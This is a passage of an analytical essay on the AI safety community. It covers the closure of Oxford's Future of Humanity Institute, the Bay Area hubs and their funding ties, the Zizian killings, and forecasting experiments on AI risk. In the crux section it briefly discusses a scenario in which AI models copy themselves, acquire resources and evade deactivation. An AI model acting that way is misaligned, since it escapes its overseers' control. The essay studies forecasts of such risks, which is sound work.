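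The institute took on a project, partly for the money, for the insurer Amlin, which wanted to know whether it was dangerous for the whole industry to rely on the same few models of catastrophe risk. If such a model contains an error, every company that uses it makes the same mistake at once. Forecasts of AGI that start from Cotra's model have the same weakness.

In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*. While he was writing it, the institute hired its first two technical AI safety researchers and held a study group on the drafts. The book's success in 2014 brought in much more money. By Sandberg's figures, Martin's school, Amlin and private donors had given about £4.4 million in the institute's first decade. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, together more than three times as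 much. By July 2022 its grants had passed $20 million, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute* page.

Researchers could now choose their own subjects, and Ough reports that they felt less and less pressure to publish in the usual academic way. This freedom helped them pursue unusual ideas, but it also meant that fewer outsiders could reject the bad ones. One funder became far more important than the rest, and it already employed Nick Beckstead, a former researcher at the institute.

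Just before the pandemic the institute had about 40 staff, plus interns and visitors. Its offices at Littlegate House had a central room surrounded by whiteboards, and Sandberg often failed to reach his desk because colleagues started conversations with him on the way. In 2021 the institute moved to Trajan House, which it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism and other non-profits. The shared lunch room was meant to get people from the different organisations talking. Some rules differed by employer, and the university barred its own employees from using the nap room.

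AI was only one of the Future of Humanity Institute's subjects. Its researchers also developed the idea of an information hazard, published a widely cited study of how well governments' measures against Covid-19 had worked, and asked why nobody has found alien civilisations. In its closing statement, the institute claims to have helped start AI alignment, AI governance and longtermism. Sandberg writes, more modestly, that outside associates often did most of the work of building these fields, while the institute gave them a stable place to visit and talk.

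The institute's place at Oxford also gave the ideas some of the university's prestige. *barkbellowroar's quick takes* notes that 80,000 Hours mentioned its affiliation with the institute at the foot of its website until February 2023. A student who found the site could reasonably have taken this as a sign that Oxford endorsed the advice. The affiliation showed that some people at Oxford took the subject seriously, but most of the philosophy faculty had no part in it.

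### Why Oxford closed the institute

In 2020 the faculty stopped the institute from raising money or hiring. Much of Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant remained unspent, and researchers who left were not replaced. The university has not published a detailed explanation of the freeze.

Former staff blame bureaucracy. One administrator counted 308 emails before a small grant reached the institute's account, although the funder and the university had already approved it. Hiring a senior researcher from outside philosophy was nearly impossible. During the pandemic, a team was offered a grant to extend its Covid-19 forecasts to the whole world, but gave up because the university could not easily accept money for outside programmers. Bostrom told Ough that the faculty was used to replacing one teacher of ancient philosophy with another every forty years, whereas his institute needed to change direction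 quickly.

Other insiders blame the institute's management. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had helped run it, wrote on the EA Forum that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff travelled without filling in risk assessments, and someone forgot to cancel a visitor's phone card, which left the faculty paying the bill. In 2021 the head of the institute's programme for young researchers resigned with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said he neglected his staff and the university. Sandberg partly agrees with these critics, and his criticism is more credible than an opponent's would be because he otherwise defends the institute. He concedes that it did too little to maintain its relationship with the faculty and several times misjudged how its messages would come across.

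The institute had also outgrown its host. Ough reports that it was larger than the faculty, attracted more money and attention, and employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers. *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* includes a comparison of Oxford to a coral reef and the institute to a fish that had grown too big for its hole. When staff asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, the request was badly received.

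In January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had sent to the Extropians' list in 1996, after learning that a critic was about to release it. In it he had used a racist slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He now called the email disgusting and apologised, but some of his staff thought the apology was insensitive. The university suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

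Later that year the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Bostrom told Ough that the university said it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and denied any connection with the email. In a vaguer public statement, printed in the Oxford Times, the university said that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would probably continue the work. Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024) reported a slightly different version, in which the university called the decision difficult and thanked the research team.

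None of this shows that Oxford's philosophers had examined the institute's claims about AI and rejected them. One academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers had little regard for the institute. But the faculty evidently could tolerate the subject, because it also housed the Global Priorities Institute, which studied similar questions about the far future, published in a more conventional academic form, and was still open when Bostrom's institute closed. Management and academic style therefore seem to have mattered, though a single comparison cannot establish how much.

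The institute's members had begun leaving years before the closure dispersed the rest. Its largest team left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Jan Leike, a former member, went on to lead alignment work at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. Ord stayed in Oxford at the Martin School. Others went to think tanks and government agencies. Similar warnings from an AI company, a think tank and a civil servant may therefore come from people who once discussed the subject together at the institute.

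### Houses, offices and a hotel in Berkeley

Many community members in the Bay Area live in group houses, which friends or colleagues rent together. Oxford had some shared housing too, since Bostrom and Sandberg once lodged with the moral philosopher Derek Parfit. But the Bay Area has more of the community's employers, and Transformer reports that some researchers only live with, date and spend time online with other members. Someone in that position hears the same opinions at work and at home, and switching employers may not change that.

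The best-documented shared office belonged to Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. It opened in Berkeley in August 2021 for people who worked on existential risk or belonged to the effective altruist or rationalist communities, according to *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*. About a year and a half later, Lightcone's staff decided to close it. The notice in *Open and Welcome Thread February 2023* (2023) says they wanted "a clean break".

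The organisers gave several reasons. They suspected that a lot of alignment research was hard to distinguish from work that makes AI more capable, and that people worried about AGI had contributed a substantial part of the progress towards it. Many alignment researchers had also told them that the social environment at the time made it hard to think clearly. This is unusual evidence, because people who run a hub have a motive to believe that it helps. But it rests on conversations, and the organisers did not compare the thinking of people who used the office with that of people who worked elsewhere. One organiser said his main reason was that he could do something more valuable with the time.

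Other shared offices for AI safety researchers remained in Berkeley, including Constellation and FAR Labs. In Manifund's *Lightcone Infrastructure*, Lightcone says that its format "heavily influenced" both. Lightcone turned to Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley with seven buildings, which it renovated as a venue for conferences, courses and visiting researchers. *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings* gives a typical price of $100 to $250 per person per day, with better terms for projects that Lightcone thinks are good for the world. In 2025 Lighthaven cost about $3.6 million to run, including $1 million in mortgage interest, and earned about $3.2 million. It hosted more than 35 programmes and large events in one year, according to Lightcone's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*.

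Lightcone, a small organisation, runs the community's main forum and one of its main meeting places. It also helps to publicise particular views. It designed the website for *AI 2027* and estimated that it deserved about 30% of the credit for the scenario's influence. It also worked on the launch of a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. A forum owner with such commitments could easily favour some arguments over others without meaning to. Critics can still post on the forum, as titotal did with a long attack on the *AI 2027* forecast.

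### Money, jobs and personal ties

According to Transformer, almost every AI safety researcher in the Bay Area has close friends, colleagues and lovers in their own office or at a leading AI company. Only about 1,100 people worldwide work full time at AI safety organisations, so the local circle of researchers, funders and company staff probably numbers in the hundreds. People meet at work, share a house, start relationships and later recommend one another for jobs or grants.

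Hiring can keep outsiders away even when nobody intends it to. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for a small research team, told Transformer that it was much easier to hire someone he already knew, because he would have to investigate a stranger first. This is a sensible way for a team of five with no personnel department to save time. But if every small team does it, a capable researcher in another city will have trouble getting the first job that would make them known to these teams.

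METR's ties to its neighbours illustrate this. Its results matter to the companies whose models it tests. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. Christiano now heads safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Transformer reports that he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. METR has also hired people from 80,000 Hours and from Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors.

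A personal tie can bias an evaluator in more than one direction. Someone with friends at an AI company may hesitate to publish a damaging result, especially if the company could refuse access to its next model. Someone who hopes for a grant from a donor worried about AI may find an alarming result more attractive. These pressures may not cancel out, because they may affect different people and different findings. The people Transformer interviewed mostly thought that their colleagues handled these conflicts in good faith. That is reassuring, but people with a conflict of interest may not notice its effect on them.

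Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules offer some protection. Funders can bar staff from deciding on grants to friends or partners, and evaluators can disclose who pays them and let people with no connection to the company repeat the tests. Universities have the same problem, as academics often marry each other and review their friends' work. But a biologist who falls out with one funder or department can usually find another, while an AI safety researcher has fewer alternatives.

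Funding is also concentrated. Coefficient Giving's $205 million in recent grants went to many organisations, but a single funder chose them all. A small group of donors close to effective altruism also pays for much of the training of new researchers, including MATS and ARENA, which teaches technical skills. Researchers with ideas these donors dislike can still find support from a company, a government or a rich individual, though newcomers may not know whom to ask.

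Such support can disappear quickly. Lightcone reported that most of the institutions that had once funded it had stopped or cut back, and it attributed this to political and institutional constraints rather than a low opinion of its work. It needed about $2 million for 2026 and expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. Its online fundraising page reached $1,457,155. The community's central forum thus came to depend on a few private donors to replace money that a few large funders had withdrawn.

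### What closeness makes possible

The same ties also have advantages. Researchers who trust each other can share early results, admit confusion and start a project within days. A shared office can also make unpopular work bearable. When most academics considered existential risk from AI absurd, a researcher at Littlegate House could discuss it with colleagues who knew the literature and would point out mistakes.

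In early 2020, the Future of Humanity Institute's biosecurity team noticed the outbreak in Wuhan and warned colleagues that they might have to work from home. The team was soon proved right. Because colleagues were in close contact, the warning spread quickly from a few specialists to everyone else. A false alarm would have spread just as quickly, and this case is well known partly because the warning was correct.

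Closeness also makes it hard to refuse excessive demands. People who think they may be helping prevent human extinction can find it hard to go home, particularly if their friends are staying late. Bostrom praised an administrator for working 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks at a time. After the closure, a former colleague wrote that such sacrifices had harmed some people's health, families and careers, and did not want others to imitate them. Ó hÉigeartaigh objected that the institute had praised people for working absurd hours instead of fixing the problems that made the hours necessary.

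The institute also relied on short contracts. Sandberg estimates that it offered extensions to about 30% of its hires, and he thinks this let it take chances on unusual candidates and keep those who loved the work. A philosopher replied that the policy would also drive away people with families or permanent posts elsewhere, who could not risk unemployment after two or three years. A group selected this way will tend to be young and committed, which may help explain the ages that surveys find across the wider community.

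### Rival circles in the Bay Area

The people in these houses and offices do not all agree about AI. One LessWrong user complained that opinions about AGI looked "suspiciously correlated", but still described several distinct intellectual circles. One circle includes MIRI, much of LessWrong and groups that campaign for a pause. Its members tend to give catastrophe a high probability and want to stop or slow AI development. Another includes Constellation, Redwood Research, METR and Anthropic. Its members work on practical safety methods and cooperate with AI companies, which they expect to keep building more powerful systems.

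A third circle formed around Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. The user associated it with longer timelines, more optimism about alignment and concern about too much regulation. Differences in opinion between the circles affect people's choices as well as their forecasts. A person who thinks the current approach will almost certainly kill everyone has little reason to help a company make it slightly safer, while someone who puts the risk at a few per cent may see that work as the most useful job available.

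Readers disputed the map. A member of Google DeepMind's safety team said the team had its own distinct approach, and another reader thought its members resembled the Constellation circle more than Anthropic's did. That reader added that Anthropic as a whole sees much less risk of misaligned AI than the Constellation circle does. One reader suspected that people within a circle differ from each other more than the circles do on average. The map is one person's impression, and no one has yet compared the groups by asking them the same survey questions.

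The replies also show how people treat a rival circle. One reader found it hard to respect an organisation that was "so obviously wrong" about the most important parts of its subject. Another accused Epoch of reacting to short timelines with disgust instead of curiosity. An Epoch researcher answered that he had moved towards shorter timelines himself a few years earlier, and asked for examples. These disagreements suggest that people in the Bay Area don't all believe the same things, and that a newcomer's opinion could depend on which office they work in.

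AI companies cause particular conflict because so many community members have friends who work for them. In the discussion of *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, some users thought that Anthropic builds advanced models largely to gain influence over its competitors and make its safety work look legitimate. Another asked why nobody had considered that the company might simply want to build a godlike AI before anyone else. Nobody in such an argument can observe the company's motives directly, and people who socialize with its staff will probably judge them differently from people who don't.

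### Reports of sexual harassment

In February 2023 *Time* published accounts from several women in effective altruism who described sexual harassment, coercion or assault by men in the movement. The next month Bloomberg published similar accounts from the Bay Area's rationalist and AI safety circles. Some of the women said the overlap of work, housing and romance had made it harder to refuse an advance or report abuse.

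The Centre for Effective Altruism, whose community health team handles complaints, said it had already known about several of the cases and had banned some of the accused men from its events. A board member of Effective Ventures, the charity that then included the centre, acknowledged that one of the accounts in *Time* was about him and resigned. The charity commissioned a law firm to investigate how it had handled the matter. On the forums, some members called for clear rules about relationships between people with unequal power. Others thought the articles blamed the whole movement, or polyamory, for the behaviour of individuals.

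Press accounts cannot show whether harassment is more common here than in other groups with a similar mix of ages and sexes. Finding out would require asking members and a comparison group the same questions in an anonymous survey. The structure of the community still gives reason for concern, because reporting a manager in a small hub can endanger the victim's home and future career. The manager may live with a grant-maker and be friends with the person who takes complaints. In an ordinary company, someone can report a manager to the personnel department without their landlord or friends knowing.

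This can also affect which opinions the community hears. A woman who leaves after such an experience takes her knowledge with her, and the people who remain may not know why she left. More than two-thirds of the movement's survey respondents are men, so a few departures can noticeably reduce the number of women in a small office, and a later survey would count only those who stayed.

### The Zizians

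A much smaller group, the "Zizians", has brought the rationalists the worst publicity in their history. They followed the writings of Jack LaSota, a blogger known as Ziz, and according to New Humanist never numbered more than about a dozen. Most were vegan and transgender. Ziz regarded eating meat as close to murder and believed that a future superintelligent AI would punish people who ate it. Some of the group had attended mainstream rationalist gatherings, where others knew them for taking thought experiments literally, but they later became unwelcome.

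In 2022 several people allegedly stabbed Curtis Lind, an 80-year-old landlord who had rented space to members of the group. He survived and shot one of the attackers dead. In early 2023 police found the parents of another member shot dead in their home. Lind was killed on 17 January 2025, shortly before he was due to testify about the 2022 attack. On 20 January a shootout at a traffic stop in Vermont killed David Maland, a US Border Patrol agent, and Ophelia Bauckholt, a trader linked to the group. Police detained Bauckholt's wounded companion.

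New Humanist connects the group to at least seven deaths. Six were violent, and the seventh appears to be an earlier suicide that some people blamed on the group's ideas and practices, which included going without sleep. Most of the criminal cases were still open when the magazine published. A connection with the group does not establish who committed each killing, or that Ziz or anyone else ordered it.

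People disagree about whether the wider rationalist community is partly responsible. Io Dodds, a journalist close to the movement, told New Humanist that most people have a "little alarm" that goes off when an apparently logical argument leads to a terrible conclusion. Rationalists encourage one another to question taboos and follow arguments further than is comfortable. This is normal in philosophy, but someone who learns to ignore the alarm may lose a useful protection. Dodds also remembered feeling that the fate of the world was at stake, which can make ordinary limits on behaviour seem petty.

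However, many thousands of people have read the same essays without harming anyone. A group of a dozen is roughly 0.1% of the 10,000 to 20,000 people in the rationalist and effective altruist movements, by the 2024 estimate. New Humanist also points to the group's circumstances. Its members felt excluded as transgender people, could not afford housing in the Bay Area, and ended up together on boats and in trailers, where they had little contact with anyone who might have disagreed.

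These explanations are compatible. An idea can make a few isolated people more likely to become violent and leave nearly everyone else unharmed, so the small share of people who became violent does not prove that the ideas had no effect. To show that the ideas did have an effect, researchers would have to compare the rationalists with other intense intellectual or religious movements, some of which have also produced violent splinter groups. The killings provide almost no evidence about whether advanced AI is dangerous, but they are better evidence about the care that a community owes to vulnerable people whom it attracts and then excludes.

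### Place and belief

Comparing Oxford with the Bay Area provides only weak evidence about how living close together affects people's beliefs, because the two hubs differ in many ways. The Oxford hub operated under a university, while the Bay Area hub is close to AI companies. They also differ in size, housing costs and the years in which they were most active. The hubs did not develop separately either, since people moved between them, read the same forums and applied to the same funder.

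People who work in the same building can still disagree, as Ord's colleagues did in 2017, when their eight forecasts had medians ranging from 2024 to 2079. Belonging to a university does not guarantee outside criticism. The Future of Humanity Institute met less of it as its private funding grew, although it remained part of the faculty. A group can also keep an unpopular subject alive until others take it up, as the institute did with existential risk, whether or not its estimates of that risk are right.

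People in a hub may agree without having persuaded one another. Suppose an institute hires 100 people, half of whom expect AGI within twenty years. It renews the contracts of 40% of that half and 20% of the others, perhaps because the first group seems more enthusiastic. Thirty people remain, which matches Sandberg's estimate of the renewal rate, and 20 of them expect AGI within twenty years. The share has risen from a half to two-thirds although nobody has changed their mind. There is no evidence that Bostrom's institute favoured people in this way, but the example shows why a survey of the people who stay cannot measure how much their colleagues influenced them.

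Researchers could separate selection from influence by following the same people as they arrive, leave or stop meeting. The pandemic offers one opportunity because it emptied offices in Oxford and Berkeley at almost the same time. If daily contact had been pulling colleagues' forecasts together, the forecasts should have drifted apart, or at least converged more slowly, while everyone worked from home. The forums stayed open, so the comparison would measure only the effect of meeting in person. It would require forecasts dated before March 2020, and the exercise at Ord's institute shows that at least a few exist.

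## Debate experiments and forecasting records

If people in the AI safety community fear AI mainly because they rarely meet well-informed sceptics, long arguments with such sceptics should make them less afraid. If the community understands AI better than outsiders do, its predictions about AI should be more accurate. Researchers have gathered evidence on both points since 2022, most of it at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting and how to improve it.

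### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute invited two groups. One consisted of experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The other consisted of superforecasters, generalists who had predicted events unusually well in earlier tournaments. Of the 169 participants, 80 were in one group and 89 in the other, but published accounts disagree about which group was larger. Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts, wrote out their reasons and revised both in teams.

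The organisers could not reward a correct prediction of extinction in 2100, because nobody would be alive to receive the prize. For distant questions, they therefore rewarded participants for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. They also gave prizes for explanations that helped other people forecast better. Reciprocal scoring encourages careful thought if participants expect the others to think carefully, but it can also discourage unusual forecasts.

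The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The experts were more pessimistic about every threat, but the gap was much larger for AI. Months of discussion hardly changed that gap, although participants had a financial incentive to persuade one another.

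The superforecasters, like the experts, gave the largest share to AI risk when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks.

The experts were not entirely independent of the community either. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The background reading on AI also listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were 5%, and participants may have kept their own estimates close to that number. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to one in 15 million when the organisers changed the wording and the examples. People who are not used to distinguishing between such small probabilities can easily be influenced by the first numbers they see.

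Critics had other explanations for the failure to agree. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never met the arguments about AI before and could not absorb them in a few months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took the risk seriously, admitted that he had been badly prepared. He wrote that he had spent so long on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that some smart people considered recent progress in AI to be hype, which is consistent with being in what Nguyen calls an epistemic bubble. Other participants complained about the quality of the debate. One recalled that only about a third of his group joined in, and another remembered someone forecasting that fewer than 100 more people would ever be born.

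### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

The organisers chose eleven sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy and other effective altruists had recommended them. Because the organisers picked people who disagreed strongly, the gap between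 the two groups' estimates does not measure how much experts and superforecasters disagree in general.

Open Philanthropy also funded the project. Its staff recommended texts for the sceptics to read, including a series of essays by Karnofsky, and one of its experts answered their questions. Open Philanthropy had already committed a great deal of money to the idea that AI is dangerous, so it had an interest in the outcome. The sceptics hardly changed their views after doing the reading, and this result is more credible because it did not favour the funder's position.

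Over eight weeks, the participants debated on a private forum and made forecasts. Every two weeks, each also had a video call, usually moderated, with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The forecasts were about an "existential catastrophe", defined as extinction or a collapse so complete that the world's population or economy stayed at a tiny fraction of its present size for a million years.

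| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| World economy grows by over 15% in some year before 2070 | 2% | 43% |
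| AI causes extinction or another very bad outcome within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap in the main forecast shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its eleven members lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six attributed this to governments and the public taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, a reason that had little to do with the sceptics. One of the three went from 60% to 30%. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

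Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of this change the debate caused. The organisers could have asked similar people who did not talk to the other side for forecasts at the beginning of April and the end of May. If those forecasts had also fallen from 25% to 20%, the arguments would not explain any of the drop.

The participants mostly understood each other. At the end, both groups described the sceptics' case in similar terms: many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, killing everyone is hard, and the arguments for the danger are theoretical. Both also said that alignment is difficult, that progress has been fast and that competition makes developers careless. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement. In the EA Forum discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary,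 however, one reader noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's case left out its argument that many things must go right for humanity to survive. If that argument is correct, the sceptics are the ones relying on a long chain of events.

These results are better evidence that the community isn't ignorant of the sceptics' arguments than that it isn't biased. The concerned participants spent dozens of hours with capable opponents, could explain their views, and still gave catastrophe a one in five chance. The sceptics changed their views just as little after reading the community's own texts. But the organisers had chosen all 22 participants for being good communicators, and the concerned ones for presenting their side clearly. People who already defend a view in public may be the least likely to abandon it in two months, and someone who had only recently adopted the view from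 friends might have reacted differently.

### Looking for a crux

In this project, a crux was a question, usually one whose answer would be known by 2030, that could change a person's estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Its value depended on how likely each answer was and how much each would change the estimate. Suppose Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance and thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if not, she will lower it to 15.7%. By the project's standards this is a good crux for Alice, although neither answer would make her a sceptic.

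Her current estimate must also equal the average of her possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities. Here, 28% and 15.7% average to her current 20%. If the average were higher, she would be expecting to become more worried and should already be more worried. The same rule limits how far a sceptic can expect to move. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently think it more than 10% likely that they will later put it above 1%.

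The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each and four for forecasts of about an hour each. The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. It was the strongest such crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, compared with seven for the next best question.

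Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, puts the risk at 0.2% and Yael puts it at 22.9%, so they are 22.7 points apart. If METR finds the abilities, Yael will go up to 30.5% and Blake will barely move, so the gap will widen to about 30 points. If METR does not find them, Yael will come down to 19.4% and the gap will narrow to about 19. Combining their views, the chance of a positive finding is about 22%. The gap they should expect afterwards is therefore 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. That is roughly 5% smaller than today's. (Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic measure and get 5.35%.)

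Even this small reduction depends on whose probability one uses. Yael thinks a positive finding is 31.5% likely. Weighted by that probability, her two possible future estimates average to her current one, so the gap would on average stay the same. Blake thinks a positive finding is 15% likely, which would bring the expected gap down to 20.9 points. The crux is expected to narrow the gap mainly because a sceptic like Blake thinks the alarming result is less likely than Yael does, and its absence would slowly reassure her.

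A 5% reduction is small partly because the period continues for seventy years after 2030. The institute also points out that if one question could settle most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. An exception would be two people who agreed that an event would be disastrous and disagreed only about whether it was coming soon, but the participants were seldom in that position. For example, they disagreed about how very fast economic growth would affect the risk of catastrophe. Ten thought it would raise the risk, because it would show that AI had become powerful, and eight thought it would lower the risk, because it would show that people could control powerful AI. The other four expected no effect.

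### Whose change of mind would count

For each group, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would by then put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. If so, the median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers would say their p(doom) had halved. If they did, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate from 25% to 6%.

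This could be deference or a sensible inference. Three alignment researchers would probably not halve their estimates without a reason, such as a breakthrough, so someone who hears that they did can guess that they had a reason. Rosenberg and colleagues think this explanation is more likely than a wish to conform, though their data cannot distinguish the two. The inference works only if the researchers are responding to evidence. If each is waiting to see what the others conclude, their agreement is the start of an information cascade.

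The groups also trusted different people. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not change their forecasts if those researchers became less worried. One said the researchers thought so differently from him that he saw no reason to follow them in either direction. Most participants expected the researchers to stay worried, which would make the concerned group slightly more worried and have no effect on the sceptics, so the answer was expected to push the groups further apart. Concerned participants would learn more if superforecasters became alarmed than sceptics would if alignment researchers became less worried, but both groups gave most weight to their own side.

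The two groups disagreed partly because they had different starting points. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes. The concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and asked why a more intelligent AI should treat people better. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on arguments with several theoretical steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour first.

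One reader of the institute's summary suggested that the concerned group relied on theory because anyone who predicts something unprecedented has no past cases to point to. Another reader replied that this was probably true but did not make theoretical arguments more reliable. The second reader wrote that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that these had failed to persuade intelligent people chosen for their good forecasting records. The same reader added that the superforecasters would lose little by admitting a mistake, whereas AI safety researchers would have to give up the idea that they might be among the most important people in history.

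A small study from 2022 also suggests that the kind of argument matters. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine learning researchers to rate several texts about AI safety. The researchers tended to prefer technical texts written for people in their own field, and liked the more philosophical ones least. With only 28 readers, the ranking is uncertain. Readers can also enjoy an essay without changing their minds, and in Field's later experiment the warnings did no clearly better than an ordinary magazine article.

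### The tournament's predictions three years later

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts from 2022. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more.

The clearest case was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The median expert had expected an AI to win gold in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035, but AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. AI also did better than expected on three standard tests of language models. Experts had given the actual results a probability of 21.4% on competition mathematics (superforecasters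 9.3%), 25% on general knowledge (7.2%) and 43.5% on reading long texts (20.1%).

The experts gave each of these four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, the ratios could be multiplied, and the combined evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four probably have the same cause, the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models, so multiplying would count that cause four times. The weight of the evidence is probably closer to that of a single result, which is enough to prefer the experts' forecasts of AI progress but not to ignore the superforecasters.

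Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast.

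On climate technology, experts overestimated progress by more than superforecasters did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against predictions of 0.32 million by superforecasters and 0.60 million by experts. People who know a technology well may expect more from it. That tendency would make experts' forecasts look good on AI and bad on hydrogen without any difference in judgement. Two climate questions are too few to establish such a pattern, but they are a reason not to explain the AI results by expertise alone.

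The institute also checked whether participants' accuracy about the near future was correlated with their estimates of existential risk. All the correlations were close to zero, which counts against settling the argument by pointing to the better forecasters. However, the accuracy scores are a poor measure of judgement about AI because they also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons and energy. Someone could have predicted AI very well and the price of hydrogen very badly.

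### Forecasts for 2025 from people close to the community

AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, invited people to predict how AI would develop during 2025. Epoch AI reports that most of the 421 respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. The respondents resembled much of the AI safety community. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters saw a greater than 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

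| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
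| Americans who call computers or technological advance the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The respondents forecast test scores well. Two forecasts were almost exact, and the one large error was an underestimate, on cybersecurity. Only one forecast was too high, whereas most should have been if the community habitually exaggerated the pace of AI. The respondents were less accurate about AI's effects on the world, expecting far less revenue than the companies earned and far more public concern than Americans expressed. Some of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure in the questionnaire, but Epoch AI calculates that the forecast would have been at most about $19 billion even with the correct figure.

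These forecasters had an easier task than the people in the 2022 tournament. They forecast one year ahead instead of three, and many had seen the large jump in scores that came with OpenAI's o3 model just before the year began. Their median also benefited from combining hundreds of opinions. No group of sceptics answered the same questions, so the survey cannot show that people close to the community forecast better than others. AI Digest, Epoch AI and the group behind *AI 2027* jointly produced the write-up, and the questions were meant to follow the developments that matter in that scenario. A sceptic might have asked other questions, such as how many jobs AI had replaced.

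The comparison within the survey is more informative. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to predict higher test scores than those who expected them later, but their predictions were slightly less accurate, by an amount that could easily be chance. So even if the forecasters as a group predicted a year's results well, that is no reason to prefer the shortest timelines among them. People who expect the same test scores can also disagree by decades about when AI will transform the world, because they disagree about how much the tests measure.

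### From fast progress to catastrophe

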